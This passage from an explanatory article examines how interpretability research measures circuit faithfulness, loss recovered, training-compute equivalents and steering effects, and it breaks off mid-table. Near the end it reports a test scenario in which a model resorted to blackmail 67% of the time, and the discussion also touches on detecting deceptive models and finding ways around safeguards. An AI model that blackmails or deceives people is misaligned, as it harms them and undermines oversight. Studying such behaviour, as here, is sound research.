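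Wang and colleagues called this score faithfulness. They knew it was not enough, so they added two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it and the full model still behave alike after the researcher removes the same heads from both. A circuit without the backup heads would fail this test, because removing the Name Movers would badly reduce its performance but barely affect the full model's. A circuit is minimal if each of its heads affects performance, at least once some of the others have been removed. Wang and colleagues concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but pointed to gaps in it.

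### Keeping a circuit and removing it

The 87% is how much the circuit reproduces alone, which can differ greatly from how much the model would lose without it. Whole circuits can be redundant, just as single heads can, so removing one that scores 87% might barely change the model's behaviour.

A model can need a circuit to perform a task even if the circuit can't perform it alone. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) re-examined a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that identifies which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When they isolated the circuit by replacing everything else with activations from other prompts, it never gave the right answer. But removing the circuit destroyed the model's performance, whichever kind of ablation they used. The researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. For that purpose,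 the effect of removing the circuit matters more than its failure in isolation, which would matter to someone who wanted a complete account of the behaviour.

### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues also repeated the indirect object experiment and varied its details. The largest change came from ablating connections instead of heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular connections, but their test left every connection between the 26 heads intact, including ones outside the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also ablated the connections outside the circuit, the average score rose to nearly 150%, meaning that the isolated circuit favoured the right name by about 1.5 times as much as the full model did.

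A version of the circuit that scores 150% is less faithful than one that scores 87%, because 150% is further from 100%. The 150% version could be missing components that normally suppress the right answer.

Smaller choices also affected the score, which rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the 87% only with surprisingly few prompts, about four. They suspect that a coding oversight divided the intended number of prompts among the sentence templates. An average over so few prompts still reflects particular names, which could push the model towards particular wrong answers. The score also depended on the order of the names, with one of the two sentence patterns scoring consistently higher.

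Scores for single prompts varied enormously, with some above 10,000%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the model's hides this spread, as with recovered fractions. Few prompts scored near 100%, so the average describes the task as a whole much better than it describes a typical prompt.

Miller and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a tiny model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The isolated circuit had originally got 58% of prompts right, slightly more than the full model's 56%. Restricting the circuit to the token positions its discoverers had specified greatly lowered the score. Switching from resample to mean ablation greatly raised the score of the version defined by connections.

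They argue that it makes no sense to ask for the best circuit for a set of prompts until someone has chosen the ablation, because that choice partly defines the task. This is a stronger claim than that researchers should report their settings. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply it to score well, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that information in place.

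The evidence from Miller and colleagues includes tiny transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had done fairly badly on these models. But the reference circuits assumed zero ablation while the methods used resample ablation, and two of the methods ablated whole components even though the reference circuits consisted of connections. Once Miller and colleagues matched the settings, all three methods found the reference circuits perfectly.

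There can still be good reasons to choose one ablation over another. A circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections, so the 150% is a fairer result for the full diagram than the 87%. But sometimes no setting is clearly right. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues address this in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) with software that reports six checks instead of a single score. They note that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

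### Scoring circuits of every size

A circuit that includes the whole network always scores 100%, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Researchers often set the size by including every component whose estimated effect passes a threshold, and the choice of threshold can produce odd scores. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports circuits for two kinds of temporarily ambiguous sentence. One circuit in Pythia-70m scored 3.48, where 1 would match the full model, while two circuits in a Gemma model scored 0.07 and 0.23. Lowering the threshold moved the scores towards 1, but slowly and unevenly.

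Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, avoid picking a threshold. They define faithfulness as

f = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score),

where each score is a logit difference. This has the same form as the recovered fraction from patching, with a circuit in place of a single component. A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections up to all of them. Plotting f against size gives a curve, and the benchmark summarises it in two ways.

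The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best. The ratio ranks a circuit with f = 1.5 above one with f = 1, but the distance ranks it level with one with f = 0.5. Mueller and colleagues think the ratio suits researchers looking for components that help with a task, while the distance suits those who want to explain everything the model does, including what hurts its performance.

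On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits had a distance of 0.75, while the best methods had distances of 0.02 or 0.03. One of these, the best method overall, uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, which takes much less compute than patching every connection. Its distance was 0.00 on the same task in Llama-3.1 8B, but 0.22 on hard science questions, where random circuits had a distance of 0.74.

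The random score of 0.75 is the area obtained if every circuit up to half the model has f = 0 and the complete model has f = 1 (0.50 + 0.25). The same arithmetic shows that large circuits dominate the score. A method that recovers nothing with 10% of the connections and everything with 20% would score 0.15, while one that needs only 1% would score about 0.01. Both scores look excellent beside 0.75, although the second circuit is a twentieth of the size of the first and presumably far easier to understand.

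Mueller and colleagues also tested the methods on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where they could check the connections directly. Patching each connection exactly had given the best score on GPT-2 small, but here it scored 0.28 at ranking connections, below the random control's 0.44, where 1 is perfect. This may be partly because the method is slow, so they had to run it on fewer examples. Even so, a method that does well at reproducing a behaviour may not find the right parts.

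### Loss recovered

Circuits explain one behaviour at a time. Sparse autoencoders are more general. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of features. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and each rebuilt activation is a weighted sum of a few features. Researchers hope the features will correspond to ideas people recognise, such as a language or a city.

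The dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly. To see how much the errors matter, researchers put the rebuilt activation into the model in place of the original and measure the model's loss on ordinary text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. They then calculate

loss recovered = (loss under ablation − loss with dictionary) / (loss under ablation − original loss).

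Suppose the loss is 2 in the original model, 3 with the dictionary inserted, and 13 with the whole layer zero-ablated. The loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%.

But the model is now much worse. Its loss has risen from 2 to 3, so the probability it typically gives the right token has fallen from about 13.5% to about 5%. The 91% is high because the denominator is very large. The ablated model's loss of 13 is worse than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, so almost any approximation of the layer would recover most of the difference. The next table uses the same dictionary and changes only the reference point. The last two reference losses are invented for illustration.

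| What counts as 0% | Its loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the layer | 13 | 91% |
| Uniform guessing among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 89% |
| Guessing from how common each token is | 7 | 80% |
| A much smaller language model | 4 | 50% |

*Dmitry’s Koan*, an essay on precision in interpretability, gives an extreme case. An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences and runs on a personal computer. With an untrained network's loss as the baseline, an n-gram model using sequences of three or four words explains almost all the loss of a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Yet nobody thinks it explains Llama, and its text would be worse than that of GPT-1 or a much smaller transformer. The essay concludes that researchers can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision" and should state that scale.

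Reporting the plain increase in loss avoids the inflated denominator, but the same increase can be worse in one model than in another. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The easy improvements come early in training, and the later, smaller ones are harder to achieve. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which used one dictionary to describe several stages of a model's training, is an example of this problem. Inserting the dictionary raised the loss less at early stages, which the paper attributes to the already high loss of the less trained models.

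### Converting loss into training compute

Bushnaq prefers a different unit, training compute. The researcher inserts the dictionary into the model, measures the loss, and uses a scaling curve, which relates loss to training compute, to estimate how much compute is needed to train a model to that loss. Dividing this by the original model's training compute gives the share recovered.

The best result Bushnaq knew of on this measure came from a dictionary of 16 million features that OpenAI had trained on a single layer of GPT-4. With the dictionary inserted, the model performed about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. He guessed that most other dictionaries would score between 1% and 10%, or less. Studying how features in different layers interact requires several dictionaries at once, which could lower the figure further.

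Returns to compute diminish, so the first tenth of the compute accounts for much of what a model learns, and the 10% doesn't mean that the dictionary misses 90% of what GPT-4 learned. Models with equal loss can also behave differently. A large model with a faulty dictionary might keep its rare knowledge but make mistakes on ordinary sentences, while a smaller model might handle ordinary sentences well but lack that knowledge. Bushnaq suggests that researchers also talk to the damaged model to find out what it has lost.

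The usual objection is that the right scaling curve is hard to find. A reply to Bushnaq made this point and preferred the plain increase in loss, though it agreed that loss recovered is misleading. This is a serious problem because small errors in the curve have large effects. In the example above, the dictionary raised the loss from 2 to 3. Suppose each tenfold cut in training compute raises the loss by 0.25 in this range. Then a loss of 3 corresponds to four such cuts, and the dictionary recovers 0.01% of the compute. If each cut raises the loss by 0.5, it recovers 1%. A researcher who was unsure which curve applied would be uncertain by a factor of 100, although either answer would be a useful correction to 91%.

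*Dmitry's Koan* suggests another way to use weaker models for comparison, which suits the many experiments that don't produce a replacement for the model and so give no loss to convert. The researcher can repeat the experiment on checkpoints from earlier in the model's training, whose losses are known. If the proposed mechanism is already present in a checkpoint with a much higher loss, it can't account for the difference between that checkpoint and the finished model. This method requires saved checkpoints, which developers don't always release.

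### Decomposing weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report the share of training compute for a newer method, which breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, so they could look up on its training curve when it first reached a given loss. Their method splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and estimates which pieces matter at each token. Of about 10,000 pieces in use, an average of 205 mattered at any one token.

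The next table shows how the model performed with different pieces left on. The loss recovered is calculated here from the losses, counting uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens as 0%.

| Pieces left on | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82% |
| Those that matter, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 98.4% | 27% |
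| Those with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 12% |
| Those with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8% |

Every row looks almost perfect by one measure, but most look poor by the other. The 82% figure is the least informative about the explanation because it comes from running all the pieces at once, and the method trains them to add up to the original weights. The important claim is that a couple of hundred pieces are enough at each token, but the result is 12% or less when only the pieces with some estimated importance stay on.

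Bushnaq and colleagues compare their range of 8% to 27% favourably with OpenAI's 10%, because they replaced a whole model and OpenAI replaced one layer. They add in a footnote that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute with similar efficiency. The difference in scale is another reason for caution, since a tenth of GPT-4's compute still produces a capable model, whereas a 67-million-parameter model is too weak for difficult tasks even when intact.

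Bushnaq and colleagues also searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal would do the most harm. If those pieces don't matter, removing any combination of them should do little harm. The model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, in the same units as the loss. They acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to the longer searches, though they doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. The figures in the table therefore hold for ordinary ways of removing the unimportant pieces, but not for the most harmful ones.

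The new method also did well against transcoders, which are dictionaries that imitate a whole perceptron layer. With all four perceptron layers replaced, it raised the loss less for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting parts. But it had been trained on the model's final output, whereas the transcoders had been trained on one layer at a time. When both had the same training goal, the new method no longer had a clear advantage, although the transcoders did worse than it when tested on something other than their training goal.

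Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend weight decomposition to larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B, by tying each piece of the weights to a feature of the activations. They judge a piece mainly by whether it makes sense and whether editing it has the intended effect. In one test, a language model saw five text samples, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. For a layer of Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their pieces and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

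Their method also found pieces of weight matrices that perform known functions in the indirect object circuit, including detecting the duplicate name and moving the other name to the output, without any training on the circuit. This is evidence for the account of what the heads do, which the 87% measurement did not test. But pieces can be easy to interpret and still leave out much of what a model computes, so the odd-one-out score can't be used in place of a share of the loss.

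### Does an explanation need to reach 99%?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion, contains the most direct argument about how much of a behaviour an explanation should account for. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the indirect object paper, were sceptical of the field's progress. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team, defended it.

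The discussion began with induction heads, the heads that let a model continue a repeated sequence. Shlegeris claimed that there are no such heads, in the sense of heads that "induction" explains well. By his favourite measure, the hypothesis might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda asked whether he meant that replacing the heads with code for strict induction would recover 1% of the loss caused by mean ablation. Shlegeris said that the code would recover far more, perhaps 10–20%, and Greenblatt agreed, based on experiments he had worked on. The 10–20% figure was partly a guess, and Greenblatt thought it might be very sensitive to the choice of model.

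Nanda's test is much stricter than the one behind the 87%, because it removes the real heads and keeps only the description of them, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the real heads and removed everything else. Shlegeris made the same distinction later in the discussion, arguing that even if only a few heads matter for a behaviour, researchers still have to show that their explanation describes what those heads do.

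Nanda's best example of a well-explained component was an attention head in GPT-2 small that performs copy suppression. When earlier layers are about to repeat a word from the text, the head lowers that word's score. Researchers he supervised had restricted the head to this kind of operation and recovered 77% of the loss on ordinary text. With a more specific account of how the head decides where to attend, the figure fell to 30–40%. Both figures describe the same head, so readers need to know how detailed each explanation is before comparing scores.

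Shlegeris did not consider 30–40% a complete explanation, and thought the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability". He reasoned that if loss is measured relative to mean ablation, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover a very high share of GPT-4's loss without accounting for anything that makes GPT-4 more capable than GPT-2.

Greenblatt put the threshold at about 99%, based on what he called napkin math. He estimated that an explanation would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if it accounted for less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a model that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs. He worried that an explanation that accounted for 90% would cover only abilities that were never a safety concern.

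Suppose the word-frequency model has a loss of 7, the weaker language model 2.1 and the stronger one 2.0. The weaker model then recovers (7 − 2.1)/(7 − 2.0) = 98% of the stronger one's performance. Someone could therefore explain the weaker model perfectly and score 98% without knowing anything about what the stronger one had gained.

Nanda suggested moving the zero point by measuring how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation accounts for. Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the number and leaves open how high it must be. He is right, but the new scale makes the remaining gap easier to see. With the losses above, an explanation that reaches 2.05 scores 99% if zero is set at the word-frequency model's loss, and 50% if it is set at the weaker language model's. Shlegeris himself proposed a similar test, in which an explanation taken from a large model would have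 to bring a small model 80% of the way to the large model's performance on tasks where the large model is vastly better.

Nanda found the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compelling but didn't accept the 99% threshold. He expected models to be large stacks of simple rules that interact in messy ways, which would make 99% nearly unreachable. He also argued that the safety-relevant difference between two models lies in a few crucial places where only the stronger one gets the answer right, rather than in being 1% better everywhere. If so, a researcher could study those places directly and learn a good deal about them even if the explanation's overall score was low.

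They also disagreed about what the missing share consists of. Nanda thought that part of it could be damage from the ablation itself. Shlegeris saw no reason to assume this, since the explanation might be wrong in some important way. Comparisons with matched nulls suggest that ablation does cause such damage, but its contribution to a given shortfall has to be measured in each case. *Dmitry's Koan* adds another harmless source, the network's memorisation of individual training examples. Each memorised example lowers the loss slightly, and an explanation that had to include every one would be unusable. The percentage alone doesn't show whether a 1% shortfall is mostly memorised quotations or mostly the model's best reasoning.

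Both sides agreed that some claims need a higher share than others. Nanda accepted that listing all of a model's features to rule out a deceptive one would need something like 99.9%. Greenblatt doubted that even 100% would be enough, since parts that a person understands individually might combine in unforeseen ways. He thought showing that a model is deceptive could be much easier, because a partial understanding might be enough to construct inputs that bring out the behaviour.

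For more modest aims, Nanda thought explaining an important part of a behaviour, or the gist of it, might be enough. He asked what the others would think of an explanation that covered 20–60% of a behaviour and led someone to discover a new way around a model's safeguards. Greenblatt said he would welcome the discovery and credit it to the use of the explanation, but would not treat the mediocre explanation itself as much evidence. Nanda's team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards tasks with testable results, as he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

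## Measuring effects by steering

Loss recovered and faithfulness measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation covers. Steering tests a narrower claim, that a particular direction in the model's activations represents a concept, such as calm or the Golden Gate Bridge, and that the model uses that direction. If so, pushing the activations along it should make the concept more prominent in the model's output. The same direction can do almost nothing or reduce the output to gibberish, depending on how hard the researcher pushes, so the size of a steering effect is meaningful only if the paper also states the strength.

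### Finding and adding a direction

The simplest direction is the difference between the model's average activations on two sets of text, one with the concept and one without, as in the earlier example of the medical chatbot. The researcher can also get a direction from the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart, from a feature in a sparse autoencoder, or by gradient descent on the text she wants the model to produce. She then adds the chosen direction d, scaled by α, to the activations while the model writes.

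The strength α means little by itself because d can have any length. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, mostly used a strength of 0.8. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) gives about 0.005 as a safe starting point for all the models it covers. These values can't be compared directly because the two studies may have scaled their directions differently. Dividing the length of the added vector by the length of the activation gives a more informative measure. If activations typically have a length of 50, adding a vector of length 5 is a 10% disturbance, whatever the value of α.

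Even this ratio is incomplete, because adding a vector usually changes both the angle and the length of an activation. For example, adding a vector that is as long as the activation and at right angles to it turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, steering methods differ mainly in how they combine these two changes. The dose also depends on how many tokens the researcher steers. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) found that steering a few tokens, sometimes just one, often kept much of the effect of steering the whole response and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

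### Dose-response curves

Pharmacologists face the same problem with drugs, so they measure the effect at many doses and plot a curve. The same can be done for steering, with steering strength in place of dose. The threshold is the lowest strength with a reliable effect, the plateau is the largest effect the direction can produce, and the half-maximal strength is the strength that produces half of the plateau effect. A second curve on the same plot shows unrelated behaviour, and off-target damage begins at the strength where that behaviour starts to get worse.

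The usual formula for the main curve is the Hill equation, which Archibald Hill devised in 1910 to describe how haemoglobin binds oxygen:

E = E_max × αⁿ / (αⁿ + α₅₀ⁿ).

For steering, E is the change in behaviour at strength α, E_max is the level at which the effect plateaus, and α₅₀ is the strength that produces half of E_max. The exponent n sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of E_max takes an 81-fold increase in strength if n is 1, but only a ninefold increase if n is 2.

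The Mechanistic Validity project illustrates the curve with a hypothetical example. A researcher steers a model with a direction for subject-verb agreement, the rule that makes "the keys are" right and "the keys is" wrong. She measures accuracy on agreement and perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 18.4 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 18.4 equally likely next tokens. The fitted column below, added here, comes from the Hill equation with E_max = 9.8 points, α₅₀ = 1.33 and n = 2.35.

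| Strength | Accuracy | Gain (points) | Fitted gain (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.1% | 0 | 0 | 18.4 |
| 0.5 | 63.0% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 65.4% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 71.8% | 9.7 | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| 10 | 71.9% | 9.8 | 9.7 | 26.7 |
| 20 | 68.1% | 6.0 | 9.8 | 41.2 |

A paper that tested only strength 20 would report a gain of 6.0 points, but strength 2 gives a larger gain with almost none of the damage. The last row also shows a limit of the Hill equation, whose curve can level off but never fall. The numbers are invented, so the good fit in the other rows isn't evidence about real models.

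As steering strength increases, the measured effect often rises and then falls. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each next token changes with strength. Most tokens related to the target concept become more likely and then less likely again, while unrelated tokens peak earlier. In one example, a single target token keeps becoming more likely as the others become less likely. A researcher who counted only one word related to the concept could therefore find that stronger steering made the concept less common.

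*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations* found that effects rose steadily with steering strength, but its curve also marks a collapse point beyond a "sweet spot". Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) report in *From Attribution to Action* that Diallo and colleagues asked 190 people to rate text that a model had written while steered towards six emotions at eight strengths. Strength had a significant effect on the perceived intensity of five of the emotions, but past a certain point readers found the text progressively less coherent.

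Some effects appear only in a narrow range of steering strengths. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and counted how often it restarted its answer and improved it. The study tested ten strengths around a reference level set separately for each feature. Successful self-correction was most common at a strength slightly below the reference level, where it occurred in 1.0% of responses. With weaker steering there was little to correct, and with stronger steering the model couldn't recover. The study also found that applying one strength to every feature steered some too strongly, producing gibberish, and others too weakly. Using the same strength throughout a comparison therefore doesn't make it fair.

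### Selectivity

Pharmacologists call the range between a drug's useful and harmful doses its therapeutic window. In the hypothetical example, the project sets the window at strengths 1 to 5, but both ends are matters of judgement. Perplexity is slightly raised at strength 0.5 and 16% higher at strength 5. A researcher who would accept a rise of only 2% would have to end the window just above 1. Researchers can avoid arguing about the limits afterwards by setting the smallest effect of interest for both measures before running the experiment.

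The project also proposes a selectivity index, the on-target effect divided by the off-target effect. At strength 2 this is 7.1/0.7, or about 10, which the project compares with conventions from drug development. By those conventions, a drug with an index below 10 is not selective and one above 100 is acceptable. But the numerator is in percentage points of accuracy and the denominator is in units of perplexity, so the index depends on how the researcher writes down her results:

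| Accuracy gain | Off-target damage | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 percentage points | 0.7 units of perplexity | 10 |
| 0.071 as a proportion | 0.7 units of perplexity | 0.1 |
| 7.1 percentage points | 0.037 units of loss | 190 |
| 11.4% above the starting accuracy | 3.8% above the starting perplexity | 3 |

All four rows describe the same experiment. By the borrowed conventions, the direction is borderline, hopeless, acceptable or poor.

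Drug selectivity normally avoids this problem because it is a ratio of doses or concentrations. The therapeutic index, for example, is the dose toxic to half of recipients divided by the dose that works for half of them. A value of 10 means that the toxic dose is ten times the effective one, whatever unit the doses are measured in. The threshold of 10 makes sense for a ratio like that, but not for a ratio of two effects on different scales.

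The same can be done for steering. In the example, the half-maximal strength is 1.33. If damage means a 10% rise in perplexity, interpolating between the rows puts it at a strength of about 3.6, which gives a dose ratio of 2.7. If damage means a doubling of perplexity, the strength is about 17 and the ratio is 13. The researcher still has to define damage, but the ratio no longer depends on her units.

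She also has to decide which other behaviours to check. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. Many were asymmetric, so steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second while steering towards the second weakened the first. A selectivity figure based on one unrelated benchmark would miss nearly all of these effects. The study counts the statistically significant side effects for each behaviour, but this count doesn't show how many are large enough to matter.

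### Steering compared with prompting

One way to judge the size of a steering effect is to compare it with the effect of asking the model for the same thing in a prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *AxBench* for 500 concepts in two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They built each steering direction from 144 short texts, half of which contained the concept, and steered the model as it answered everyday instructions. For the prompting comparison, they had a language model write a prompt about the concept and put it before the instruction.

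Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it incorporated the concept (C), how well it addressed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three marks is 0. An answer with marks of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent answer that is all about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the question scores nothing. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on half of the ten instructions, and reported the score on the other half.

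They also tested how well each direction detected its concept in new text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a passage containing the concept gets a higher detection score than one that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The table shows averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
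| Full finetuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, a cheaper form of finetuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Classifier weights | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The classifier's direction detects concepts about as well as any method, but adding it to the activations hardly changes the text. So researchers can't assume that a model's behaviour depends on a direction just because they can read a concept from it accurately.

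If prompting counts as 100%, the difference of averages scores 27% and ReFT-r1 scores 61%. These percentages are useful for judging control but are weaker evidence about explanations. A prompt can influence every layer, while each steering method here changes only one, so a direction may be part of the mechanism even if it can't reproduce a prompt's effect. The autoencoder's poor result may also be partly due to its feature labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular words rather than broader ideas.

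Better steering directions have since narrowed the gap with prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores on this benchmark 0.28 to 0.32 points above the best earlier steering methods it tested, although prompting still scored highest. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some recent steering methods beat prompting on the *AxBench* score. But that score covers only two kinds of side effect, so they also measured how steering affected the models' knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and handling of harmful requests.

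They tested 23 methods, including prompting and finetuning, on the instruction-tuned versions of the same two Gemma models. They divided the damage on each of eleven measures by that measure's range and averaged the results. A method called A-PSR, which adjusts the strength at each token, raised the concept mark by 1.30 points out of 2 in the larger model, with average damage of 0.12. In both models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. Averaging could hide a serious problem, because average damage of 0.12 could mean a modest loss on all eleven measures or a loss of two thirds of the range on two and none on the rest.

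Yang and colleagues also tested whether the effects carried over from English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. These are the results for the smaller model, with every change in marks out of 2:

| Method | Prompts | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | English | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompting | Other languages | 1.03 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
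| A-PSR | English | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| A-PSR | Other languages | 1.34 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | English | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Difference of averages | Other languages | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The difference of averages had the same effect on the concept in every language, but its side effects were more than twice as large outside English. A researcher who measured only the target behaviour would have concluded that the direction transferred perfectly. Concept and relevance are marked on the same scale, so dividing the gain by the loss makes more sense here than it did for accuracy and perplexity. In English, prompting gains 8.6 marks in concept for each mark lost in relevance, A-PSR gains 2.7 and the difference of averages gains 1.2. A mark for relevance may matter more to a user than a mark for the concept, though.

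Yang and colleagues found that some weak interventions had beneficial side effects, improving performance on unrelated measures. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these gains, which suggests that the direction was tied to those other behaviours. If any small disturbance had helped, steering in the opposite direction would have helped too.

### Steering in 36 models

*AxBench* covers only two closely related models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested two steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A model shown "hot → cold" and a few similar pairs will usually answer the next word with its opposite. Both methods are meant to produce the same behaviour without showing the model any pairs.

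A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. The researcher adds it to the activations at one layer on a new prompt. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with worked examples, and it replaces the activation on the new prompt, much as in patching. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared the model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when given five worked examples. The table shows the percentage of model-task pairs that reached each level.

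| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| At least 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| At least 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

Da Silva and colleagues searched over eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, or 2,048 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They took the highest score, using 50 test items per task. With so few items, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so the best of 2,048 results will be partly luck. They describe this approach as optimistic, but the vector still fell short of 90% in nearly half of the pairs.

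The measure also tends to overstate the vector's effect because it doesn't subtract the model's accuracy without the vector. A model that gets 30% of items right unaided and 60% right after five examples would score 50% even if the vector did nothing. As with loss recovered, the result depends on which baseline is treated as zero.

The search also tested the explanation behind function vectors, that a small number of heads carry the information about a task. For naming capital cities in one Mistral model, the vector had no useful effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The better conclusion is that this model spreads the information over many heads, but a study that used only the default settings would have recorded that steering failed. Other tasks, such as translation into English, worked best with few heads.

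These percentages can also hide variation within a task, since steering can work on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. Braun (2026) found that effect sizes differ between samples and are unreliable for many behaviours.

### Random directions as a control

Adding a large enough vector in any direction will change what a model writes. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same place, which serves the same purpose as a matched null for ablation. Yang and colleagues used a more realistic control. They divided the training texts into two groups at random and subtracted one group's average activation from the other's. This direction comes from real activations but has no systematic connection to the concept being tested.

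An independent forum post, *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, shows why such controls matter when the outcome is the rate of a behaviour. In its test scenario, the model used blackmail 67% of the time. Gentle steering at layer 16 along a "desperate versus calm" direction lowered this rate to 13% towards calm and raised it to 80% towards desperation. The model kept writing coherently in both cases.

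The drop is 54 percentage points and the rise only 13, partly because a rate of 67% has less room to rise than to fall. But the asymmetry remains on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit. Calm lowered the log-odds of blackmail by 2.6, and desperation raised them by 0.7.

At twice the strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left most outputs coherent, while random directions of the same strength destroyed the model's ability to write. The author also compared coherence, which was essential because blackmail disappears when a model writes gibberish. In another experiment in the post, the author found a different direction that could be read from the activations, and ablating it cut blackmail from 67% to zero. This effect was larger than that of gentle steering towards calm, but it occurred only because the ablation broke the model. Adding or subtracting the direction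 barely changed the rate. The author puts the probability that the emotional steering effect is real at about 80%, so the result needs replication.

Testing a random direction can rule out that any push of that size would have worked, but it can't show that the steering direction represents what the researcher thinks it does. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset of actions that are taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They gave four models multiple-choice questions in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, and extracted directions that should push a model from one judgement towards another. They then changed which letter stood for which judgement, keeping the directions and the strength fixed.

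With the original letters, steering moved the score of the intended answer by 4.63 relative to its rival, on a log-probability scale. This is a very large effect, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 100, and Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the average effect of five random directions of the same length. When they reassigned the letters, most of the effect stayed with the old letters:

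| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended judgements |
|---|---|---|
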